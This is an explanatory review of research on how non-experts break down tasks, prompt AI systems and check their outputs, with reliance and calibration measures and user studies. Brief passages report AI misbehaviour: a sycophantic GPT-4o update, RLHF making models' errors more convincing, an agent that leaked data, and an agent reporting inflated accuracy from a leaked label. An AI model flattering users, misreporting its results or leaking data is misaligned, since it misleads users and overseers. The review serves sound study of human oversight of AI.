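# How well people without expert training can break down tasks, prompt AI systems and check their outputs

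## What does working with an AI system ask of a person, and who counts as a non-expert?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude let people attempt work they were never trained to do. A shop owner can ask for a sales forecast, or a designer for a working web page. The person still has to decide what they want, explain it to the system and judge the result, and people vary considerably in how well they do this. Research on those differences has grown quickly since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Much of it concerns non-experts, meaning people who know little about the subject or method a task requires, though they may well be experts in something else.

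Each of these systems runs on a large language model. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text until it can generate, translate or summarise text (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A prompt is the user's input, usually a typed request but sometimes an image. An agent is a model with tools attached, such as a web browser or access to the user's files. After one instruction it can plan, edit files and run code with little or no human oversight. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes "uncertain outcomes along the way". These systems still state false things as fact and write faulty code, and Bengio and colleagues note that when the system is an agent, it is harder for people to step in before a mistake does harm.

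*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from doing the work to steering it, which means framing the problem, deciding what to delegate and verifying the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports how this work was divided in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). A typical session had about four rounds, and in each round the agent took around ten actions and wrote 2,400 words on average. On those figures, a user who sends four messages is responsible for nearly 10,000 words of output.

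Longer AI runs make this harder. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that such runs give the user fewer chances to intervene, so more depends on the first instruction and the final check.

### Decomposing, prompting and checking

Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, compare the user to a manager who hands work to a team. A manager needs to know the goal, break it into tasks that other people can carry out, and assess what they deliver. They base the comparison on metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Their recurring example, an ordinary work email, illustrates all three skills.

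Task decomposition means splitting a job into smaller steps that can be done and checked one at a time. For example, someone emailing new colleagues about a project first decides what the email is for, such as explaining where the project stands and asking for feedback, and then decides what goes at the top. If they skip these steps and ask an AI system for "an email about the project", they will still get an email, but the system will have filled in its purpose.

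Prompting means turning the plan into an instruction. The writer knows that the new colleagues are informal with one another, that the delivery date moved last week and that the feedback must arrive by Friday. The system has none of this information unless the writer supplies it. The difficulty is noticing which facts are missing from the prompt, because they hardly feel like information to someone who already knows them.

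When the AI returns a draft that reads well, the writer still has to check that it gives the new delivery date, promises nothing the project cannot keep, and asks for feedback. Anyone who reads the language can judge the tone, but catching a wrong date takes knowledge of the project. If the email also explained why a server had failed, checking that part would take knowledge of servers. The writer also needs to know roughly how good their own judgement is, because overconfident people stop checking too early. If the draft has problems, the writer has to decide whether to reword the prompt, split the job differently or write the email by hand.

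Tankelevitch and colleagues add a broader decision, which they call the automation strategy, about whether to use AI for the work at all. For a two-line email, the answer may well be no.

Using an agent demands more of the same three skills. A person might ask it to find the latest figures in a shared folder, write the email and send it. They have to think about which file the agent opened as well as the wording, because an old spreadsheet will put a wrong number into an otherwise good sentence.

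### Expertise is relative to the task

People fairly often use AI systems for work outside their own field. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages that US users in eight occupation groups sent to ChatGPT. A model matched each message to the work activities that the US Department of Labor lists for different occupations. Most messages (61.5%) concerned generic work such as writing emails or scheduling, while 21.8% concerned work from the sender's own occupation and 16.8% work from another occupation. Excluding generic messages, 43.5% concerned another occupation's work. Designers had the highest share of such work, at 35.2% of all their messages. These figures don't prove that the senders were inexperienced, because a marketer who has built financial spreadsheets for ten years would still have the next one counted as finance work.

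We can describe non-experts better by separating three kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is working knowledge of the task's subject, such as marketing, medicine or accounting. Technical expertise is skill in the method, such as programming or statistics. AI-use skill is familiarity with AI systems and how to instruct them, whatever the subject. A person can have any one of these without the others, and whether they count as an expert in each depends on the task.

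Two cases in Anthropic's study of coding sessions show that expertise depends on the task. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust, despite years of technical expertise in other areas. An accountant who has almost no technical expertise and has never used Python, another programming language, can still be the expert on a script that reconciles accounts, provided they can state the rules it must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

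Domain expertise is hard to measure separately from skill at using AI. Anthropic had a model read each transcript and rate the user from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who tended to correct whom. These are sensible signs of knowing a subject, but they also reflect skill at using AI, so the rating probably mixes the two.

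Ma and colleagues used self-ratings to separate experts from novices. Their 20 participants, all professionals at one large technology company, rated their experience and confidence in seven areas of data science before building a model to predict which employees would leave. The researchers call the result "in-domain expertise", but it is mostly technical expertise, so a personnel manager who knew why people resign but knew no statistics would have been rated a novice. Job titles were only a rough guide to who counted as an expert. The expert group included all five data scientists, two product managers and one of the five software engineers. The other four software engineers counted as novices for this task.

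Evidence that using AI is a distinct skill comes largely from comparing new users with experienced ones. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. According to research reviewed in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, experienced users stand out by planning in their opening messages and verifying more thoroughly. These differences could mean that people learn the skill with practice, but they could also arise because people who get poor results early on give up and drop out of the comparison.

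### Missed errors can travel beyond one user

If an accountant accepts a faulty script, the accountant's firm bears the consequences. But developers also use human judgements of AI outputs to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters typically see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely. This procedure cannot by itself distinguish correct answers from those that raters mistakenly believe are correct.

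*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that people rating a model's answers may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it, or mark up a wrong one because it looks convincing. This is part of a general problem, called scalable oversight, of how people can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on human feedback can make its errors more convincing.

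Ordinary users also contribute to this process. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model markedly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward. The company thinks this probably amplified the sycophancy, since users can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small trial suggested that users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update four days after the release started.

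*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that many ratings of AI answers have little basis. In the study, 50 people chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. The study tested whether people hold on to their own preferences, not whether they can spot factual errors, and the page showed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with.

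Training can absorb some errors in the ratings. Wu also trained two reward models on data with randomly reversed ratings, and the strength of the signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the ratings were reversed, depending on the model. But the usual accuracy measure barely showed the damage, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the ratings were reversed. Reversals did far more harm on close calls, which are presumably the pairs that raters without expertise are least sure about. In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model for passing an objective test instead. Advice, reports and emails seldom have such a test, so people's opinions count for more.

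### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance to different conditions, such as working with or without an AI system. Any sizeable difference between the groups then probably comes from the condition rather than from the sort of person who chooses to use AI. An uplift study makes this comparison against a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Other controlled experiments put every participant through all the conditions. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks and an agent that delivered correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a silent defect, which is an error in work that looks finished and that no failed check reveals. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could count how often people missed them. The weakness of experiments is that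 their tasks tend to be unrealistically short and self-contained, with little at stake.

A think-aloud session gets closer to real work. Participants say what they are thinking as they go, while researchers record the screen and the prompts. Ma and colleagues used a task from an actual hiring process and could see when a participant stopped questioning the agent and let it run. Two researchers classified all the sessions separately and largely agreed. But the study had only 20 participants, all from one company, with 30 minutes for the main task. It cannot establish how common a behaviour is or what causes it, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. Talking aloud may also make people more careful than they would be on their own.

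Usage records have the opposite strengths. They cover hundreds of thousands of real tasks but show researchers very little of what happened afterwards. Chin and Richmond could not observe how good an output was, whether anyone used it or whether a specialist reviewed it. Anthropic judged success from the transcript, partly by whether the user confirmed it, and acknowledges that managers may score well because they are more likely to say when they get what they asked for. Checking is especially hard to observe. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* sorts what users do in 9,830 conversations into delegation, description and discernment, which come close to decomposing, prompting and checking. This method can detect users questioning the model's reasoning in the chat, but not users opening the finished document and comparing it with the source by hand. The companies that publish these analyses also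 sell the products, and outsiders usually cannot examine the private conversations the analyses are based on.

Surveys and interviews are the way to learn about trust, confidence and motives, which logs don't record, but they are poor measures of how carefully people check. Ma and colleagues asked participants how involved they stay when they work with an agent, then watched them work. Seven of the 12 novices had claimed more involvement than they showed, and none had claimed less. The question was about their usual work and the task was unfamiliar, which may explain part of the gap. A deeper problem is that people don't notice some lapses as they happen, as Dissanayake and colleagues found when they interviewed 12 regular users. One interviewee didn't realize they had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that did not exist.

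## How are over-reliance and good checking measured?

In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's own reports of how much they relied on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice. Researchers therefore prefer to measure reliance by giving people questions with known answers, letting them use an AI system, and comparing the answers they accepted with the correct ones.

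The simplest measure is overall accuracy, the share of final answers that are right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 16 of them reported overall accuracy. But much of the score comes from the AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, calculate this effect for job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. They assume that a candidate who can do the human part of a task passes, and that one who can't submits the AI's reply. If the AI's reply passes with probability f, and the candidate can do the human part with probability s, the chance of passing is f + (1 − f)s. If the AI alone passes 80% of the time, a candidate who can never do the human part has an 80% chance of passing, and one who can do it half the time has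 a 90% chance.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) from under-reliance (rejecting a right one). A change that reduces one and increases the other can leave accuracy the same.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The usual remedy is to split the questions by whether the AI got them right and score people separately on each part. This gives two conditional probabilities:

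- P(person right | AI wrong), the chance that the person is right given that the AI is wrong
- P(person right | AI right), the chance that the person is right given that the AI is right

Overall accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong, weighted by how often each happens. If the AI is right on 90% of questions, the questions it gets wrong make up 10% of the average. Someone who used to catch half of the AI's errors and now catches none therefore loses five percentage points of overall accuracy.

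An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why reliance on correct and incorrect advice should be measured separately. Adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it did not make people better at catching errors. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within what chance could produce.

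### Answering before and after the advice

Conditional accuracy can't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. A person who ends up wrong alongside the AI might have made the same mistake alone. To find out, researchers ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. This design comes from older research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor framework. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used it.

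*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures that compare people's answers before and after they see the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people switch to the AI's answer. The weight of advice, used for numerical questions, is how far they move towards the AI's answer as a fraction of the original gap. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. Both measure how much people rely on the AI, but not whether they should.

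Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that take correctness into account:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person adopts the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

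Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and then sees an AI's answers. At first, both are right on 50 and both are wrong on 10, only the AI is right on 25, and only the person is right on 15. The person then switches to the AI's answer on 10 of the 25 and keeps their own answer on 12 of the 15. Relative AI reliance is 10/25, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 12/15, or 80%. If the person changes no other answers, their final score is 50 + 10 + 12 = 72. A second person who starts with the same answers but switches on 20 of the 25 and keeps only 2 of the 15 has ratios of 80% and 13%, and the same final score of 72.

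Neither ratio includes the ten questions that both the person and the AI got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all cases where the two initially agreed, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. That is reasonable, but it leaves out cases where the AI confirms a mistake the person was already making, which matter a good deal for non-experts.

Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance barely changed (71.9% and 69.5%). The researchers took the high self-reliance in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise.

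On a yes-or-no question, a self-reliance of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They switched to right advice 29.6% of the time, so they changed their minds about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. With explanations, they switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, a better but still small gap of about eight points.

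Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are hard to interpret separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised the first ratio and lowered the second. A researcher who reported only one ratio could have called the explanations a success or a failure, depending on which ratio they chose.

### Hits and false alarms

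Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to advice, counting it as a hit when a person follows right advice and a false alarm when they follow wrong advice. On yes-or-no questions where the person and the AI disagree, the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals one minus relative self-reliance.

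Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong. It is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of right advice the person follows, the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they follow, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, and someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2. Response bias is minus half the sum of the two z values. A positive bias means that the person tends to reject advice, whether it is right or wrong.

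Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejecting advice. Under-reliance was the more common failure in these experiments. The design may contribute to that, since people had already committed to an answer and may have been reluctant to change it, whereas someone who asks an AI for a finished report has no earlier answer to defend.

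How much people should favour the AI's advice depends on who is better at the task. In one of the datasets, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy and people managed 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, account for this by comparing how often a person sides with the AI in a disagreement with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. They define over-reliance as siding with the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. They measure the loss from siding with it too often separately from the loss from siding with it on the wrong questions, and weight both by how serious the mistakes are.

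Over-reliance is usually judged only by the outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues instead that accepting an AI's advice is appropriate if the AI is likely to do better than the person, even when the advice later proves wrong. This seems fairer to the person, who can't know the outcome in advance. But it requires estimating who is likely to do better, and non-experts often can't make that estimate well.

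Peh and colleagues define the terms the other way round for checking a document. A hit is an error the person corrects, and a false alarm is a true statement they change. Suppose a report contains four false statements and sixteen true ones. A reader who changes all twenty would get a perfect score on a test that counted only hits, despite showing no ability to tell false statements from true ones.

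### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 40 right has a gap of zero.

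*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that a language model's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which answers are likely to be wrong, and this applies equally to people. Someone who gets 60% of answers right and reports 60% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence gives no clue about which answers to check again. A separate measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

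### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of how overall accuracy can mislead. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, reasoning puzzles, and questions about whether an AI's message was deceptive or a household robot's plan was unsafe. The researchers chose datasets that were hard for a screening model, so the AI systems made many errors.

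People worked either unaided or with one of two kinds of assistance:

- Candidate answers: Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. The order was random, and people couldn't see which answer the model favoured.
- Subtasks: Gemini 3 Flash split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also edit its answers.

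Three people judged each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. The table scales the results to 1,000 items. The unaided answers appear twice because Sonnet and Gemini made different errors.

| Condition | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, split by Sonnet's errors | 498 of 653 | 127 of 347 | 625 |
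| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 of 653 | 71 of 347 | 617 |
| Unaided, split by Gemini's errors | 493 of 634 | 132 of 366 | 625 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 565 of 634 | 80 of 366 | 645 |

With candidate answers, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but people corrected only 20.6% of the AI's errors, down from 36.7%. With subtasks, overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, but the share of the AI's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Judged by overall accuracy alone, candidate answers would seem nearly harmless and subtasks would seem helpful.

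People often missed the right answer even when it was on the screen. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but another listed candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed candidate picked the right one. The subtasks also left people less to do than intended. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. They also judged whether the AI was wrong by the answer it gave when working alone, which was not always the answer a person saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy on questions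 about bias by over 30 points, but candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions.

On the cultural questions, candidate answers raised individuals' accuracy from 60.2% to 66.9%, but raised the accuracy of three people's pooled answers only from 71.0% to 71.6%. Groups probably gained less because assisted people tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't cancel out. Corrections of AI errors also fell among individuals, by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 with subtasks when every dataset counts equally.

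The study also tried to combine human and AI answers after collecting them. If someone could always pick the right answer whenever either source gave it, Sonnet and unaided people together would get 780 of 1,000 items right. When people were given candidate answers, that maximum fell to 724, because they contributed fewer corrections of their own. Shi and colleagues then tested rules for choosing between the answers without knowing which was right. These rules were to take the more confident answer, to use the human answer when the model's confidence was low, and to use both confidence scores to predict which answer was more likely to be right. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

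Weak confidence signals are part of the reason. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among the three people. One rule always chose Gemini, so it lost all 418 corrections that people could have supplied. Those corrections are valuable because, on seven of the eight datasets, unaided people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though they were less accurate overall.

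### What the measures leave out

All these measures need an answer key, and much everyday work has none. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. A report or an email may have several good versions, and the user can keep one paragraph and rewrite the next, which is neither acceptance nor rejection. Peh and colleagues suggest testing such work by switching off the AI after candidates submit it and asking them what their document says. An accurate description counts as correct even if the document is wrong, so the test measures whether candidates know what they submitted separately from whether it contains errors. So far they have tested their framework mainly on simulated candidates.

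The ratios also don't account for the time spent checking, so a person who verifies every line may score perfectly but save no time by using AI. Rewarding speed would be worse, because it would favor people who forward the output unread. Peh and colleagues therefore report time separately, and only for candidates who pass. Time is also a poor substitute for a measure of quality, since Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time did not consistently improve accuracy.

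Measures of over-reliance and checking don't count errors that nobody has labelled, and wrong labels can make good judgement look like over-reliance. Shi and colleagues describe a transcript of an AI agent at work that people helped by an AI assistant had called suspicious. They agreed with the assistant but contradicted the official label. When the researchers read the transcript, they found that the agent had leaked data.

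Finally, studies differ in which questions they include when calculating the over-reliance rate. In the worked example above, the AI was wrong on 25 questions, and the first person ended up wrong on 13 of them, which many studies would report as 52% over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 15 questions that the person had initially got right. The person ended up wrong on 3 of those, so the over-reliance rate would be 20%.

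## How well do non-experts break a task into steps?

How much a person has to check, and at which points, depends on how they divided the task beforehand. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) illustrates this with a user who wants to turn blunt notes about a colleague's talk into friendly feedback, with suggestions for each of three problems: crowded slides, a wandering structure and no contact with the audience. Given the whole task in one prompt, a language model wrote an impersonal paragraph that did not offer concrete suggestions for all three. The researchers then split the task so that one prompt extracted the problems from the notes, another collected suggestions for each problem, and the last combined everything into a paragraph. The new version covered every problem and had a more constructive tone.

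Some of that gain came from giving a weak model less to do at once, and a current model would probably manage the paragraph in one attempt. But splitting the task also helps with stronger models. Each output is short enough to read properly, and the user can remove a bad suggestion before it goes into the paragraph, where it would be harder to spot. The user also decides which suggestions to include. With a single prompt, the model makes that choice, and the user may never realise there was one.

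### Predicting departures without a record of who left

In data analysis, a default choice can make the whole result worthless. That can happen in the task Ma and colleagues set, which was to predict which employees will leave a company. The task was originally given to job candidates, who had several days and no AI. The study's eight experts and 12 novices had 30 minutes and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent. They had to build a prototype to help a product manager decide whether the idea was worth engineers' time. It had to be a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, and include a recommended type of model, working code, example predictions and a discussion of what real use would require.

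The data described employees' working weeks, with columns for hours of meetings, email and collaboration, but did not record which employees had left. Participants could read this in the brief, so dealing with the missing information was part of the task.

A predictive model learns from examples. It needs a label, which is a column holding the right answer for each employee (left or stayed), and features, which are the columns it may use to predict that answer. Before the study, the researchers tried giving the agent the entire brief in one prompt. It fell into a trap that works like this:

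1. The agent invents the missing label from columns it already has. For example, it might calculate a risk score that rises with after-hours work and falls with collaboration, and mark the highest scorers as having left.
2. It trains a model to predict this label and gives the model the same columns as features.
3. The model recovers the rule from step 1, which is easy because it has everything the rule used.
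4. The agent tests the model against the invented label and reports accuracy of about 90% or more.

That accuracy measures only how well the model recovered the agent's own formula. The calculation uses no data on who actually left, so the figure would be just as high if after-hours work had nothing to do with leaving. Data scientists call this label leakage, because the inputs include information that defines the answer. Removing the risk score from the features doesn't fix it if the columns used to compute the score remain.

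An accuracy of 90% would be weak evidence even with a real label. If one employee in ten leaves, a model that predicts everyone will stay is right 90% of the time.

### A sound way to split the task

Ma and colleagues graded the notebooks with a rubric that implies a better order of work. As a list of steps, it might look like this:

1. **Find out what the data contains.** Look for a record of departures and write down what its absence means. The prototype can show how a model would run, but only real personnel records can show whether it predicts anything.
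2. **Choose a stand-in for the label.** State which behaviour supposedly comes before a departure, and why. Mark a plausible share of employees as leavers (the rubric accepts roughly 5–20%) and add some randomness, so that no simple rule reproduces the label exactly.
3. **Keep the label and the features apart.** List the columns that define the label and the columns the model will see, and remove any that appear in both lists. Alternatively, use earlier weeks to predict a label taken from a later week.
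4. **Set aside test data before preparing the rest.** Choose measures that suit a rare event, such as the share of leavers the model finds.
5. **Train a simple model.** Treat a nearly perfect score as a reason to return to step 3.
6. **Write up the results as a simulation.** Explain what real use would need, including genuine records of departures, privacy protection and human oversight.

Almost anyone could do step 3, which only compares two short lists. The hard part is knowing that the lists must not overlap. Someone who asks the agent to "build the model" combines steps 2 to 5 into one, so they never see that there is a decision to make about columns.

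### Who split the task, and what they produced

The researchers sorted participants by how they planned the work. In the table, completeness is how much of the required notebook they delivered, and validity is how well they handled the missing label, the construction of a substitute, leakage and testing.

| How they planned | People | Experts among them | Average completeness | Average validity |
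|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted in the brief | 9 | 3 (33%) | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 (17%) | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and decomposed | 5 | 4 (80%) | 18% | 65% |

In one study, half of the experts broke the task into steps, compared with one of the 12 novices. The participants who did this finished very little in 30 minutes. The time limit put them at a disadvantage because the original assessment allowed days, and it is unclear from the study whether they would have produced better notebooks with more time.

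The validity figures are much less reliable than they look. With five people in a group, one notebook can change the average a lot, and Ma and colleagues did not test the differences between these groups statistically. They compared participants who understood their own notebooks well with those who didn't, and the gap in validity (62% against 51%) was not significant. The scoring may also have favoured the decomposers. Graders skipped the items on leakage and testing if a notebook contained no trained model, so people who never trained one were not marked on the mistake that most others made.

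Of the 15 notebooks that contained a model, 11 had the leak, and none of the participants who wrote those 11 noticed it. They were seven of the nine novices who built a model (78%) and four of the six experts (67%), so expertise alone gave little protection. Only two participants noticed the leak or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists who had broken the task into steps.

Experts and novices differed more in what they understood afterwards. The researchers checked whether participants could describe the model they built, how they made the label and which features they used, and whether they knew about the missing label and the leak. Experts averaged 51% and novices 22%. Expert scores varied widely, and three of the eight experts scored zero. No novice scored above 60%. One expert left nearly everything to the AI, handing the work to three subagents, and ran out of time before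 reviewing their output.

The seven people who understood their work best completed 30% of the notebook on average, while the eleven who understood it least completed 76%. This difference was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that delegating caused the poor understanding. Two novice designers delivered everything the brief required and scored zero on understanding. One of them sent only two prompts, the first containing the brief and a request for a plan, and the second asking whether the prototype met the listed requirements. The list did not mention leakage, so a notebook could meet every requirement and still be worthless. Another novice had several agents criticise one another's work, and the leak remained after that check too.

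The designer who sent two prompts had described their usual way of working as human-led, and was one of the seven novices who overstated their involvement. On a five-point scale, novices rated their involvement an average of 1.1 points higher than the researchers observed, while experts rated theirs 0.1 points lower. Only four of the 20 people changed their rating after the task.

A third designer, a novice who lacked the necessary concepts, slowed down and spent the session asking the agent questions, including what right-censoring means (people who are still employed when the data ends may leave later). The designer still finished with almost nothing built and couldn't recall the details afterwards. These results show problems that can occur, but with so few participants they are weak evidence of how often.

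### Asking for the whole thing at once

An earlier study, *Learning Programming of Agent-based Modeling with LLM Companions* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar divide in a different kind of work. The researchers watched 30 people build simulations in NetLogo, a programming language for simulating many individuals that each follow simple rules. The "agents" in the title are these simulated individuals, not AI agents. Participants brought their own projects, such as modelling how honeybees regulate the temperature of a hive. They worked first with ChatGPT and then with NetLogo Chat, the researchers' own assistant.

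In their first prompt, 11 of the 13 novices asked for the entire simulation, while 9 of the 17 experts started with a small part. One novice described a whole model of people spreading political views and then spent 20 minutes asking ChatGPT to fix the code, without success. One expert began by asking for code that draws a rectangle. When his next request failed, he pasted in the working code and asked for one change to it. The result still wasn't right, but it ran and was close to what he wanted.

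By the end, most participants had recognised the value of small steps, but novices still needed to know which steps to take. Chen and colleagues found that novices lacked a basic understanding of how to build a simulation, knowledge of NetLogo's terms, experience of finding bugs and practice with language models. Practice with language models seemed the easiest of these to acquire. One novice had some success by asking ChatGPT what the job would involve before starting, and then asking about its suggestions.

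The experts in this study knew more about programming, but more of them had also used ChatGPT for it before (11 of 17, against five of 13 novices). Their smaller first prompts may partly reflect skill at using AI. A classroom study of 36 students who used Google's Gemini for data analysis homework, *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2025), points more towards technical expertise. Students who rated their technical expertise higher got better grades, but familiarity with AI did not predict grades. Decomposing prompts was one mark of effective use. However, many of the students' skills were correlated, which made their effects difficult to separate.

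Most people in the simulation study used a free version of ChatGPT from 2023, and models of that time handled the NetLogo language badly. Many participants learned to split the work because broken code forced them to ask about one piece at a time. Today's models would get much further with a request for a whole simulation, so users may lose this useful warning. In the task about departing employees, the agent could deliver a finished notebook with an impressive score, so the novices had no obvious sign that they should go back and take smaller steps.

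### Tools that supply the steps

Software can divide a job for people who don't know how to do it themselves. In *AI Chains*, an early attempt at this, Wu and colleagues built an interface that let users see each step, edit its output and rearrange the sequence. They tested it with 20 employees of a large software company, none of them specialists in machine learning. Each person either rewrote the feedback on the talk or made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris, once with a chain of prompts and once with an ordinary text box that used the same model. Two raters who didn't know which version had produced which result preferred the chained result in 85% and 80% of the comparisons.

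The chain also showed people uses of the model that they had missed. With the text box, four of the ten people making flashcards used the model only to translate, although the prompts supplied with the task showed that it could also propose sentences. With the chain, one step proposed situations a traveller might meet, the next wrote sentences for those situations and the last translated them.

But the researchers had designed these steps themselves, so the experiment shows that people benefit from a good decomposition, but not that they can create one. It offers some evidence that they can adapt one, because at the end 15 of the 20 participants suggested at least one change to the chain, and 11 got a change of their own to work.

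Later tools had the AI write the steps for each new request. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared two such designs with an ordinary chat:

- **Stepwise:** the AI shows the assumptions and code for one step, which the user can edit before it continues.
- **Phasewise:** the AI shows its assumptions for the whole task, then a plan, then the code, and the user can edit each of them.

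The 18 participants all knew Python and regularly analysed data. The researchers chose tasks that the AI failed in every trial run. One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked the brand's sub-brands. Participants felt more in control with both new designs and found the results easier to check, but they did not complete more tasks or work faster.

In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat, ten times with the phasewise design and eight times with the stepwise one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants knew how to code, and one said that "you have to know how to code" to check the result. The designs also discouraged some useful corrections, because when people changed an early assumption, the system regenerated everything after it and discarded their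 later edits. People therefore tended to leave early assumptions alone.

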